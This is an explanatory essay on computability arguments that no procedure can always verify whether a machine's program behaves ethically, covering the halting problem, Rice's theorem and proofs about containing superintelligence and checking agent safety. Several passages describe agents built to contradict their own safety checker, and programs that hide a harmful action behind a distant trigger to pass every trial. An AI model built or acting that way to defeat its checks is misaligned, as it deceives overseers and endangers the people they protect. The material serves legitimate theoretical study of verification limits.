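# Undecidability arguments against mechanically checking whether machine behaviour is ethical

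## Programs, decision procedures and formal descriptions of ethical conduct

Machine ethics is the study of how computers and robots ought to act and how to build them so that they do. Some in the field hope to check this mechanically, by writing down what counts as acceptable conduct and using software to determine from a machine's program whether the machine will always behave acceptably. Several authors have argued from the theory of computation that no procedure can give the right verdict for every possible program.

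The mathematics dates from the 1930s, but its use in ethics is recent. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, responded to proposals to program the laws of war into autonomous weapons. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, objected to words such as "guarantee" and "prove" in writing on the safety of general artificial intelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the argument to hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considered a more modest case, in which an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends that lecturers discuss claims about verifying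 "aligned" AI right after they prove the undecidability theorems.

### Agent programs, ethical descriptions and checkers

An agent program determines what a machine does in response to its inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a program R that receives data D from the outside world, and a machine that acts on the output R(D). Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, adds that the machine acts exclusively on that output. This condition allows a verdict on the program to count as a verdict on the machine, which it could not if, for example, a loose wire could also move the robot's arm. Jilk's model suits a machine that operates continuously. The agent acts, the environment returns a new input, and the agent acts again. Each action may depend on all earlier actions and inputs.

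An ethical description is a formal statement that sorts agent programs, or single actions, into acceptable and unacceptable. Jilk uses a set of "Good" histories, and a program passes if it never turns a Good history into one outside the set. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) instead uses a list of properties, each with a priority and a mark showing whether it is a strict rule. In its example, "never endanger human life" has priority 100 and "never deliberately lie" has 50, so a lie that saves a life ranks above a truth that leads to a death. These definitions leave open whether a description captures ethics correctly.

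A checker is a procedure that takes an agent program and an ethical description and returns a verdict. The arguments place few limits on it. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, for example, knows the rule, can read and run the code, and has unlimited time, so neither secrecy nor a time limit explains its failure.

### Decidable, confirmable and the halting problem

These arguments concern yes-or-no questions with infinitely many cases, such as "does this program stop on this input?" A question is decidable if some procedure always stops and gives the right answer for every case. It is confirmable if some procedure eventually answers yes in exactly the cases where yes is correct, but may run forever on the rest. Textbooks also use the terms "semi-decidable" and "computably enumerable" for confirmable questions. Pérez-Acle compares a confirmable class to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it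 rings.

The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. This is called the halting problem, and the substance of the result is in a 1936 paper by Alan Turing. Suppose that some program H decides the question, so that for any program p and any input x, H finishes and correctly reports "stops" or "runs forever". A program's text is a string of characters, so a program can receive any program's text as input, including its own. Let D be a program that takes the text of a program p and runs H on the pair (p, p). If H reports "stops", D enters an endless loop; if H reports "runs forever", D stops. Now consider what happens when D runs on its own text. If D stops, then H must have reported "stops" for the pair (D, D), but that report makes D loop forever. If D runs forever, then H must have reported "runs forever", but that report makes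 D stop. Both cases are contradictory, and anyone who had H could write D in a few lines, so H cannot exist.

Any proposed solution to the halting problem fails for some program. Englert and colleagues list three ways it can fail: it predicts that a program will stop when it never does, it predicts that a program will run forever when it stops, or it gives no answer. The halting problem is still confirmable, because one can run the program and answer yes if it stops. The opposite question, whether a program runs forever, is not confirmable. If it were, one could run the two confirming procedures side by side, and since one of them must eventually answer, together they would decide the halting problem.

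The undecidability of the halting problem means that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Individual cases can still be decided. Anybody can prove, for example, that a program consisting of a single endless loop runs forever. For any one program and input, either the procedure that always prints "stops" or the one that always prints "runs forever" is correct. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) therefore overstates the result when it describes an undecidable problem as one on which "the algorithm will loop forever" and infers that machines cannot determine in advance whether they are capable of finding a solution at all.

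"Procedure" here means anything that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape for memory, can carry out. The Church–Turing thesis holds that this covers every step-by-step method that a clerk could follow with pen and paper. There is a lot of evidence for the thesis, but it is not a theorem. Fox also defends a physical version, on which no device that obeys the laws of physics can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Quantum computers would be faster at some tasks, but they would not solve the halting problem. If Fox is right, better hardware will not make it possible to check mechanically for a property that is undecidable.

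Logicians extend the undecidability of the halting problem to other questions by reduction, which is a computable translation of one question into another that preserves the answer. Consider the question of whether a program stops when it starts with no input. For any program p and input x, we can write a program q that ignores whatever it receives and runs p on x, with x copied into q's own text. Then q stops without input exactly when p stops on x. A procedure that decided whether programs stop without input would therefore also decide the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. Proofs that an ethical question is undecidable can use the same method, translating the halting problem into the ethical question to show that the ethical question is at least as hard. A translation in the other direction would show only that the ethical question is no harder than the halting problem, which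 would not prove it undecidable.

### A dispensing robot and its three rules

Take a robot that dispenses medicine on a hospital ward. Its agent program reads the clock, the call buttons and the patients' records, and it issues commands such as "dispense", "answer" and "publish". The hospital lays down three rules:

- Never give a patient a second dose within six hours. This is a prohibition: something must never happen.
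- Answer every call for help eventually. This is a duty: something must happen at some point.
- Publish reports that do not depend on a patient's diagnosis. This is a rule of confidentiality.

These rules correspond to the norms that Pérez-Acle studies. Like him, one can treat each rule as a separate problem and leave aside what the robot should do when two rules conflict.

Englert and colleagues remark that embedded systems, the computers inside other devices, are not supposed to stop. The ward robot should run indefinitely, so its behaviour while running matters ethically, but whether it halts does not in itself. Engineers generally state requirements on such behaviour in temporal logic, which supplements "and", "not" and "if" with operators that refer to later moments. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) starts from the common linear form,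 which describes a run as a single sequence of moments, and adds operators for what an agent believes and what it is trying to achieve.

Three operators are enough here. "Always A", written G A, is true at a moment if A holds then and at every later moment. "Eventually A", written F A, is true if A holds then or at some later moment, however distant. "Next A", written X A, is true if A holds one step later, and X³⁶⁰ A if it holds 360 steps later. Let a step be one minute, and consider a single patient. The prohibition becomes

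G (dose → X ¬dose ∧ X² ¬dose ∧ … ∧ X³⁶⁰ ¬dose)

or, in words: always, if the robot gives a dose now, it gives none at any of the next 360 steps. The duty is shorter:

G (call → F answer)

The formula requires that whenever there is a call, there is an answer at that moment or later. One answer would therefore satisfy it for three earlier calls at once. Using a separate signal for each bed fixes most of this problem, but the example shows that a formula can be precise and still differ slightly from what the hospital meant.

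To check that authorisation comes before any dangerous action, Drechsler and Plump have the system record whether it has authorisation, and require that record to be positive at every dangerous action. The robot's prohibition can be written more simply in the same way. The robot keeps a flag, "recent dose", that stays true for six hours after each dose, and the rule is that "dose" and "recent dose" never hold together. This rule has the same form as Pérez-Acle's safety norm, which requires that, for every number of steps t, the program has not performed the forbidden operation within t steps.

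The duty has no deadline, and this is deliberate. Drechsler and Plump's emergency property demands assistance within a fixed number of steps after the system detects a threat to life, and a log of those few steps is enough to show that the system failed. With a bare "eventually", an unanswered call is never proof of failure, since the answer may still come. (A log can of course show a second dose that came too early. How the rules compare in difficulty is a subject of its own.)

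Confidentiality fits neither pattern, because a formula of linear temporal logic describes one run at a time and this rule compares two. It requires a run with the diagnosis "infected" to produce the same report as a run with "not infected" when everything else is the same. Pérez-Acle writes this as Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1), meaning that program p must publish the same sequence of values whichever value a secret bit has. His definition ignores when the values appear, but it is still demanding. A report that lists the drugs a patient received would break the rule whenever the drugs depend on the diagnosis.

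### One run, any input, or a single act

"Does the robot break the dose rule?" can mean three different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The one-run question is whether a particular program gives a second dose too early on a fixed input, which includes everything it will receive from the ward. Alfonseca and colleagues' "harming problem" is of this type, since it takes a program together with one particular input. If the run is certain to end, the question is easy to answer by running the program in isolation and observing what it does.

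A hospital about to buy the robot wants to know instead whether the program breaks the rule on any input. Englert and colleagues have this any-input question in mind when they imagine an engineer of doubtful character who supplies the software for a railway switch. The software may misbehave only after a certain date or sequence of signals, as some computer viruses did. They prove that the any-input question remains undecidable even for programs guaranteed to stop on every input within a number of steps proportional to the input's length. Anyone can settle the one-run question for such a program by waiting for it to stop, but there are infinitely many inputs, so no one can check them all this way.

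The single-act question is whether a robot's next act, such as pressing "dispense", satisfies a description that refers to later events, such as "an act after which no second dose follows within six hours". The robot's program is left aside, and the press is a single motor command with no internal structure to analyse. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) defines permissibility in this forward-looking way. Each available action has a set of branches, which are sequences of events that could follow it. An action is permissible if all its branches are acceptable. If no action meets that standard, the permissible actions are those whose acceptable branches have the highest total probability.

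As long as the branches form a finite list of finite sequences, a computer can work through them. Undecidability can arise when the events that follow include the run of another program. In Jilk's example, an agent builds its own successor, which could be any program, and the act of building is Good only if the successor behaves well. In the ward example, pressing "dispense" may also send an order to the pharmacy's computer, which runs its own software before releasing or withholding the next dose. By contrast, the robot can check a description that concerns only the past, such as "no dose in the last six hours", by consulting its log.

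*How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) confuses whether one procedure can check every program with whether a particular program can be checked. It treats an action as a Turing machine, defines a good action as an "arbitrary" machine and a bad action as a "specific" one, and concludes from Rice's theorem (which extends the halting result to nearly every question about what programs compute) that nobody can decide that a good action is good. But every machine is a specific machine. A procedure for arbitrary programs is one that works on any program it is given, and the lack of such a procedure does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Jilk makes this point explicitly, giving the example of an agent that outputs no actions, which is easy to verify.

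### Why the arguments grant a precise description

Philosophers disagree about whether ethics can be stated as exact rules. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that there is also profound disagreement over which inferences are valid in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The undecidability arguments either assume these disputes are settled or set them aside. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose a "best-case scenario" in which people can state a perfectly reliable set of controls in a programming language. Jilk assumes agreement on which consequences are desirable, and admits that reaching it would be extremely difficult. Englert and colleagues decline to define morality and rely on cases where nearly everyone would prefer the same one of two options. Fox distinguishes three problems: working out what people want from machines, stating it precisely enough,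 and making sure that a machine does it. His theorems concern only the third.

So the arguments do not depend on how the dispute over formalisation turns out. If ethics can be stated exactly, the theorems apply. If it cannot, mechanical checking fails earlier, because there is nothing to give the checker. Sceptics about formal ethics cannot claim the theorems as support either. Pérez-Acle stresses that each of his norms has a short, exact description in ordinary arithmetic (the dose rule fits on one line) and lacks only a procedure for checking it.

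## Proofs that reduce the halting problem to an ethical question

There was a very similar proof in computer security three decades before Englert and colleagues wrote about autonomous weapons. Fred Cohen, then a graduate student, devised the computer virus as an experiment in November 1983 and demonstrated one on a shared Unix machine a week later. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly determine in every case whether code is a virus.

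### A program that contradicts its checker

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Under this definition, a virus need not cause harm. A program that spreads through a system compressing files to save space, with the user's permission each time, is still a virus, and so is a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. The definition therefore works like an ethical description that sorts programs into viruses and everything else.

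Suppose a program D can read any program's text and correctly report whether that program is a virus. Cohen describes a program, the "contradictory virus", that runs D on its own text. If D reports a virus, the program infects nothing, and if D reports no virus, the program infects another file. D is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

The same trick works for the dose rule on the ward. Suppose the hospital has a checker for this rule, and a supplier writes a dispensing program that begins by running a copy of the checker on the program's own text. If the verdict is "acceptable", the program gives a patient two doses ten minutes apart. If the verdict is "unacceptable", it never dispenses anything, so it keeps the rule. If the checker runs forever without a verdict, the program waits forever and gives no doses, so the checker has failed to approve an acceptable program.

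A program can work with its own full text by building that text when it runs. This avoids storing a copy that would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The method comes from the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which Pérez-Acle notes applies to any general-purpose language with an interpreter. Let m be a program that takes a program text p and some data x, runs the checker on p, and acts against the verdict. For any two-input program s and any text t, let s[t] be the one-input program that results from fixing t as the first input of s. Let g be the program that takes a text s and data x, builds the text s[s], and runs m on s[s] and x. Then g[g] is the program we want, because on data x it builds the text g[g], which is its own text, and runs m on that text and x.

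Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the construction to current AI agents, in which a language model repeatedly requests programs and a computer runs them. They take any algorithm f that always finishes and labels every agent safe or unsafe. Their contrary agent runs f on its own description, then requests a harmless program if the label is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if the label is "safe". So f is wrong about this agent on every input. Because f always finishes, the agent makes each decision in finite time, so f's failure does not depend on the agent getting stuck while deciding.

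Cohen's proof repeats Turing's method, with "infects" in place of "stops", and does not rely on the halting problem. Its weak point is that the contrary program contains a copy of the checker. If a hospital kept its checker secret, no supplier would be likely to write the program that defeats it. The mathematical result still stands, because that program exists as a possible text and the checker is wrong about it, but a sceptic could fairly call the example contrived. The reductions by Englert and colleagues and by Alfonseca and colleagues are harder to dismiss on this ground, because their programs contain no checker.

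### The suspect engineer's railway switch

Englert and colleagues develop their undecidability argument through four variations on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. In the first, the trolley is heading for playing children, and you can divert it only towards workers on another track. Neither choice is simply right. In the second, the trolley is heading for an empty track, but a notorious villainess stands at the switch, apparently ready to send it at the workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. Unknown to you, she is renouncing evil. You should not shoot, but this depends on a free decision that nobody can predict. In the third, she pulls the lever, but rust has jammed the switch. Again you should not shoot, and you would know this if you knew about the rust.

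The fourth case removes all these difficulties. The railway has repaired the switch and wants to automate it. The engineer who wrote the software turns out to be the villainess, who says she has repented. She delivers the unit in person and hands over the full source code. A guard robot has to hold her until it has determined whether the software could ever, on any sequence of signals, send a train onto a track closed for repairs. If it could, the robot must keep her in custody; otherwise, it must release her and let her install the software. The code determines which choice is right. Englert and colleagues prove that no robot can choose correctly for every program such an engineer might bring. They decline to say whether a human guard could.

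In the last version of the case she also promises that, for some fixed number c, her software stops within c·n + c steps on every input of n bits. This does not help the robot enough because, according to Englert and colleagues' Proposition 10, no procedure can take a program A, an instruction i in A, and a number c for which the promise holds, and always correctly decide whether some input makes A execute i. In the railway case, i is the command that sets the switch towards the closed track.

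The proof translates the halting problem into this question. Take any program B and any input y for it, and write A as follows:

1. A stores B and y in its own text.
2. When A receives a string of n bits, it simulates the first n steps of B on y. Only the number of bits matters, and A ignores what they are.
3. If B stops during those n steps, A executes instruction i and stops.
4. If B has not stopped by then, A stops without executing i.

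If B stops on y after N steps, then every input of at least N bits makes A execute i. If B never stops on y, no input makes A execute i. So a procedure that decided whether some input makes A execute i would also decide whether B stops on y.

The engineer's promise must also hold for A. A has to simulate n steps in time proportional to n, which leaves little time for counting them. Englert and colleagues cite a known technique that distributes the counter so that counting stays fast. If the machine reads its input from a separate tape, a simpler method is for A to move one character along the input for each step it simulates and stop when the input runs out. Setting up y then takes a fixed amount of work and each character takes a fixed number of steps, so whoever writes A can also work out c.

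Suppose B stops at step 5,000. No input shorter than 5,000 bits reveals the harmful line, and there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ − 1 such inputs, a number with 1,506 digits. Even a tester who realised that only length matters would see 5,000 harmless runs, one for each length from 0 to 4,999, before the first harmful one.

Suppose that, on the ward, A runs once a day and orders one patient's doses for the next day. Its input is the record of the patient's call button, which has one bit for each minute since installation. If B stops within as many steps as the record has bits, A orders two doses ten minutes apart; otherwise it orders a single dose. If B stops at step 5,000, a three-day trial will reveal nothing wrong. If B stops at step five million, the robot will behave well for more than nine years. If B never stops, A is safe, but no trial of any length will prove it.

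A guard robot that tries every input, shortest first, will eventually expose any malicious program, since every run ends. But if the engineer is innocent, the search never ends and she stays in custody forever. Englert and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how long the robot may hold her, because a limit would only make its task harder. They also describe a military version, in which drones land on self-driving vehicles, inspect the autopilot's code for sabotage, and must use lethal force if and only if they find it. A wrong verdict either way can kill people, and the example is part of their case for banning such weapons.

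### Running a computation and then doing harm

Alfonseca and colleagues published their argument as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2021. They drop the promise that the program will stop, and they consider a single run. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether program R, run on input D, harms people. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the run if Harm returns yes and allows it otherwise. They then write a two-line program, HaltHarm, that takes a program T and an input I. It runs T on I, then calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

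Their Theorem 1 states that the harming problem is undecidable. Suppose Harm existed. One could then find out whether T stops on I by applying Harm to the program HaltHarm with the input (T, I). If T stops on I, HaltHarm reaches its second line and harms people, so Harm returns yes. If T runs forever on I, HaltHarm never reaches that line and harms nobody, so Harm returns no. Harm would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible. The dispensing robot's version would run T on I in its memory and then give the same patient two doses.

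The proof works only if the first line is harmless. If running T could hurt someone, Harm might output yes even when T never stops, so its output would not show whether T halts. Alfonseca and colleagues justify the premise by pointing out that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. That is true of the mathematical object, but on a robot, T's text might itself contain "dispense" commands. Pérez-Acle solves this problem by having the robot run T through an interpreter, which reads T's instructions one at a time and can skip any that would act on the outside world.

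A second gap in the proof is that the robot answers no calls for help while it runs T. If "harm" includes neglect, as it does in Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, then HaltHarm harms a patient whether or not T stops, by a double dose if it does and by endless neglect if it doesn't. The correct report would always be yes, so the reduction would fail. The proof works if the robot instead runs T in the background, a few steps at a time, while it carries on with its ordinary duties, because the double dose is then the only possible harm.

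Alfonseca and colleagues also write that any solution to the harming problem must simulate R on D in isolation, but their proof does not depend on this. The proof rules out every procedure that would always give the right verdict, including those that analyse a program's text without running it.

### From all programs to one superintelligent machine

Theorem 1 concerns the class of all programs, but people who worry about a superintelligent machine generally have one machine in mind. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two through Assumption 2. They suppose that the machine's program R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as input, and that R's input D, the state of the world, can include anything a universal machine could run. They also suppose that R's programming language contains at least one operation that harms people and takes a finite time.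 They conclude that the containment problem, blocking the machine when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise, is incomputable.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) accept the theorem but dispute the assumption. They argue that engineers could in principle build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary either. Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that such machines use Turing-complete languages, in which one can write any program, and take in the state of the world, and that this seems unavoidable if the machines are to help with problems like epidemics and poverty. But one can also write very simple programs in these languages, such as CSER's example of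 a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes.

Even a machine that meets Assumption 2 as stated can be easy to check. The ward robot might let nurses write scripts in a general-purpose language and show the results on a screen, while a separate ten-line routine that no script can affect controls the dispenser and enforces a six-hour lockout. This robot can simulate a universal Turing machine, it accepts arbitrary programs as input, and its language includes the command that would cause an overdose. An engineer could still verify the dose rule by reading the ten lines. The argument needs a stronger assumption than Assumption 2: that the machine's harmful act depends on the outcome of the simulated computation, as it does in HaltHarm.

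Franco and Gershenson describe an agent, which they call a relay, whose safety depends on whether another program halts. The relay has a computer run a tool p on the user's input, and if p returns an answer, the relay requests a dangerous program q. The relay is unsafe on an input x exactly when p stops on x. If p is an interpreter that can run any program, no procedure can decide, for every x, whether the relay is unsafe on x, even though the relay is a single, fixed and very short program.

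Despite this result, a hospital can still recognize and reject some unsafe programs. Suppose a ward robot runs whatever script the pharmacy sends and gives two doses as soon as the script finishes, which breaks the dose rule. Nobody has a general method for determining which scripts lead to the double dose. But some scripts plainly finish, so the program breaks the rule on some input, and the hospital should refuse to buy it.

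### What the proofs take for granted

The constructions differ in what they allow to vary and in what they assume about the programs concerned.

| Construction | What varies | Does every run end? | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen: contradictory virus | The checker, each with its own contrary program | Yes, if the checker always answers | A program that can run a copy of the checker on its own text |
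| Englert and colleagues: switch software | The program, judged over all its inputs | Yes, within c·n + c steps | Inputs of unlimited length |
| Alfonseca and colleagues: HaltHarm | The pair (T, I), judged on one run | No | A simulated computation that does no harm itself |
| Franco and Gershenson: relay | Only the input | No | A tool that can run any program |

The railway switch and HaltHarm get their undecidability from different places. HaltHarm needs runs that may never end, whereas the switch software needs infinitely many possible inputs. Neither proof applies to a machine whose runs always end and whose inputs have a maximum length, because a checker could in principle test every input. (In practice it could not test even the 2¹⁴⁴⁰ possible records of a single day's call button.)

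The result about the switch is the more relevant of the two to engineers. People who build controllers for trains or dispensers already require each computation to finish on time, but Proposition 10 shows that this time limit alone is not enough to avoid the halting problem. They would also have to limit how much of its past input the controller can take into account.

### Why a named program need not defeat a checker

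As with the halting problem, every checker fails on some program, but for any given program some checker gives the correct verdict. If someone names a program in advance, the hospital can add a line to its checker that returns the correct verdict whenever the text is identical to that program's. The new checker still fails on a contrary program of its own, whose text is different because it incorporates the new checker. Cohen illustrates both points with his first virus, which marks each infected file with the line 1234567. A command that refuses to run any file beginning with that line stops the virus. An attacker who knows about the command can change the line to 123456, and the altered virus gets through.

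Englert and colleagues' proof about the fourth trolley case shows only that no single robot chooses correctly for every engineer. For any one engineer, either a robot that always releases or a robot that always detains chooses correctly. Their description of the case as one in which a robot provably cannot recognise the right choice makes this limit unclear.

Franco and Gershenson prove that, for any length N, it is decidable which inputs shorter than N make their relay unsafe, because a finite table can list the answers. They also prove that no algorithm can produce the correct table for every N. A correct table exists for each N, but someone may have to work out its entries case by case, using new reasoning.

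Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a well-known example of such reasoning, the busy beaver problem. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols behind among all machines with the same number of internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers in general. The best candidate with five states dates from 1989 and runs for 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, a proof still required showing that about 40 other machines never stop, as people believed. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the proof, and a computer checked it. The general problem remains undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that this means the algorithm for recognising busy beavers must become more complex without limit as the number of states increases.

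The theorems do not establish how often a checker would fail on the programs that people actually submit. Alfonseca and colleagues write that anyone who decides whether machines are harmful must, at best, accept an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. This goes beyond what they prove, because a checker that sometimes declines to answer need never be wrong, and an error rate only makes sense given some measure of how common each program is. Englert and colleagues leave open whether the hard cases are rare, and point out that the meaning of "most programs" depends heavily on incidental choices such as how one encodes the text.

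A particular program can still be very hard to judge. Pérez-Acle gives an example that adapts easily to the ward. In the background, the robot checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it immediately gives a patient a second dose. The program is short and easy to read. It breaks the dose rule only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove since 1742, is false. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the robot would pass any trial a hospital could run. Nobody can certify it today, but a proof of the conjecture would let the hospital approve it.

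## Proofs from Rice's theorem and the ethical properties they cover

Englert and colleagues proved that no procedure can always decide whether a program ever sends a train onto a closed track, and Alfonseca and colleagues proved the same about whether a program harms people. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, makes most separate proofs of this kind unnecessary, so a hospital with a different rule would probably not need its own.

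A program computes a function. For each input on which the program stops, the function has a value, namely the program's output, and for all other inputs it has none. Different programs can compute the same function, as two sorting programs do when they use different methods. A property of programs is extensional if it never separates two programs that compute the same function. "Outputs 0 on input 7" is extensional. "Has fewer than a hundred instructions" is not, since anyone can lengthen a program without changing its output. A property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. Rice's theorem states that every extensional property is undecidable unless it is trivial. (A trivial property is easy to decide, because the same answer is right every time.)

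### The program that never acts

To prove this for an ethical rule, start with the most passive program possible. Let z be a program that runs forever and never does anything that anyone can see. Under the dose rule z is acceptable, because a robot that gives no doses never gives a second one too early. Now take a program q from the other side of the line, say one that gives a patient two doses ten minutes apart. For any program T and any input I, write a program r that works as follows:

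1. r runs T on I through an interpreter, so that T itself cannot act on the outside world.
2. If T stops, r starts q and does whatever q does.

If T runs forever on I, r never reaches its second step, so it acts like z and is acceptable. If T stops on I, r acts like q and is unacceptable. A checker that correctly classified every such r would decide the halting problem.

For the duty to answer calls, the verdicts are the other way round. Here z is unacceptable, because it ignores everyone, so q should be a program that answers every call. Then r is acceptable if T stops and unacceptable if T runs forever. (Calls that come in while T is running wait in a queue until q gets to them. The duty permits this, since it sets no deadline.)

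All that matters about each rule is whether it accepts or rejects z. If a rule judges programs by their visible behaviour, and accepts some and rejects others, then some program q gets the opposite verdict from z. Pérez-Acle proves the result in this general form as Corollary 3.7. He derives it from a counterpart of the Rice–Shapiro theorem, which concerns confirmable properties, and then gives the construction of r as a shorter proof. HaltHarm, the two-line program by Alfonseca and colleagues, is an example of r in which q harms people.

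### From computed functions to visible actions

Rice's original theorem does not apply to the ward robot's dose rule, because the theorem concerns only the function that a program computes. A program that never stops has no output, so all programs that run forever on every input compute the same function, the one with no values. Yet one of these programs might dispense medicine correctly for years while another might poison every patient. Only the first satisfies the dose rule, so the rule is not extensional in Rice's sense. Fox avoids this problem by assuming that a machine acts only on the output of its program, which suits a program that answers one question and then stops.

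Pérez-Acle replaces the computed function with a record of visible events. For each input, the record lists every forbidden operation and every published value in order, followed by the program's answer if it returns one. Two programs are equivalent if they have the same record on every input, and a rule is about behaviour if it always gives equivalent programs the same verdict. The record leaves out internal steps, so r is equivalent to z if T never stops.

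The record also omits the time of each event. The dose rule still fits if "a dose while the recent-dose flag is up" counts as a single forbidden operation. A deadline is harder to handle. Suppose the robot must answer each call within five minutes. While r is running T, it misses calls, so it is unacceptable whether or not T stops, and the reduction fails. To fix this, the new r answers calls promptly from the start, runs T in the background, and permanently stops answering if T stops.

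van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, point out that Rice's theorem does not directly cover robots, which keep interacting with their surroundings and respond to every input in finite time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, use both orders of construction to prove a version for robots that never terminate and do a limited amount of work in each cycle of sensing and acting, provided that the robots have access to unlimited memory and that nothing a robot did earlier can cure a later violation.

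The proviso about earlier conduct excludes some rules that are easy to check. For example, it excludes "Give no dose in the first ten cycles after start-up", because ten idle cycles at the beginning would turn a violation into compliance. A checker can decide this rule by running the program for ten cycles on each of the finitely many possible signal sequences.

### What an ethical description must be like

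The proof requires that some programs fit the description and others don't, that every program is a candidate, and that whether a program fits depends only on its behaviour.

Almost any description of ethical behaviour fits some programs and not others, but there are exceptions. Someone who believes that no machine should make decisions about lethal force rejects every weapon program, and a checker that always answers "unacceptable" applies this view correctly. Fox considers whether morality in general might also rule out every machine. It would if a moral machine had to satisfy everyone, and people disagreed so deeply that every machine violated somebody's moral standards. Fox thinks some machines are moral, relying on the philosopher Derek Leben's argument that moral theories should be judged partly by how well they promote cooperation, which a program could work out. Not every machine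 is moral, since anyone could build one that always does the worst thing available.

The proof requires every program to be a candidate because r contains T, and T can be any program. If the hospital chooses from a list of fifty programs, or accepts only programs in a language too simple to run T, r may not be a candidate, so the proof does not apply.

Ethical theories differ on the last requirement, that the description judges only behaviour. A theory that judges by outcomes seems to meet it, because two programs that act alike in the same circumstances will generally have the same outcomes, though strictly this holds only if the record of behaviour includes everything that affects anyone. Computation itself has effects, and two programs can issue identical commands but differ enormously in the electricity they use. Part of Fox's definition of a moral machine is that it must not, for example,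 need a data centre the size of the Earth.

### Judging by reasons

Other theories judge an act partly by the reason for it. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price only because it is good for business does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. Many doctors and philosophers think it can be permissible to give a dying patient morphine to relieve pain, knowing it may shorten the patient's life, but wrong to give the same dose in order to shorten it.

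Rice's theorem may still apply to these views, because an extensional property can depend on what a program would do on every possible input, including those it never receives. A program that aims to relieve pain will give no morphine to a patient who feels none, whereas a program that aims to shorten lives might. Rejecting the second program for this difference means judging it by its behaviour, even if the two programs treated every actual patient alike.

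Judging by reasons is non-extensional only if it separates two programs that would act alike on every input. Suppose one program calculates each dose from the patient's needs, another calculates which dose is least likely to lead to a lawsuit, and the two calculations always agree. Somebody who approves of the first program and not the second is using a non-extensional description, so Rice's theorem does not apply. (Whether either program has reasons in the relevant sense is a further dispute.)

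A non-extensional description can still be undecidable. Suppose the hospital does not want the robot to take patients' ethnicity into account. It could write this as a rule in at least three ways:

- The robot's actions must be the same whatever the record gives as the patient's ethnicity. This rule is extensional, and it is undecidable by the argument with z and q.
- The program must never read the ethnicity field while it runs. This rule is not extensional, because a program that reads the field and ignores it acts just like one that never reads it. But it is undecidable too: write a program that runs T and then reads the field.
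- The program's text must contain no instruction that reads the field. This rule is not extensional, and a simple search decides it.

Pérez-Acle likewise notes that rules about a program's text, rather than its behaviour, may be decidable. One must examine each non-extensional description individually to find out whether a checker exists for it.

### Fox's distinction between traits and properties

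Fox bases his criticism of Alfonseca and colleagues on this limit of Rice's theorem. He uses "property" for a collection of functions and "trait" for a collection of programs. A trait is semantic if programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. In these terms, Rice's theorem (his Theorem 3) is that a semantic trait is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. Syntactic traits may be decidable or undecidable. For example, "has exactly ten states" is a syntactic trait that can be decided by counting.

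Theorem 8 covers some of the syntactic traits. Fox divides a trait into its semantic part, which contains the programs whose equivalents all have the trait as well, and its syntactic part, which contains the rest. If neither part is empty and the syntactic part is finite, the trait is undecidable. Otherwise, one could take a checker for the whole trait, give it a list of the finitely many exceptions, and get a checker for the semantic part, which Theorem 3 rules out.

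Proposition 9 concerns limits on resources such as time. A trait is time-bounded if every program with the trait stops within the same computable limit, which may depend on the length of the input. Any time-bounded trait that at least one program has is syntactic, because adding pointless loops to such a program can make it exceed the limit without changing the function it computes.

Fox then conjectures that moral machines are time-bounded. He defines a moral machine as one whose outputs lead to morally responsible actions and which computes those outputs in a morally responsible way. He imagines a self-driving bus carrying schoolchildren, which has less than a second to choose between going off a bluff, hitting a cyclist, and colliding head-on with a car full of elderly people. If its program deliberates too long, the bus will go over the edge, whatever the program would have decided. Fox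 writes that one slow decision would not make a machine immoral, but a machine that almost always decides too late should not count as moral. If the conjecture is true, being moral is a syntactic trait, so Rice's theorem does not apply and the trait is not necessarily undecidable.

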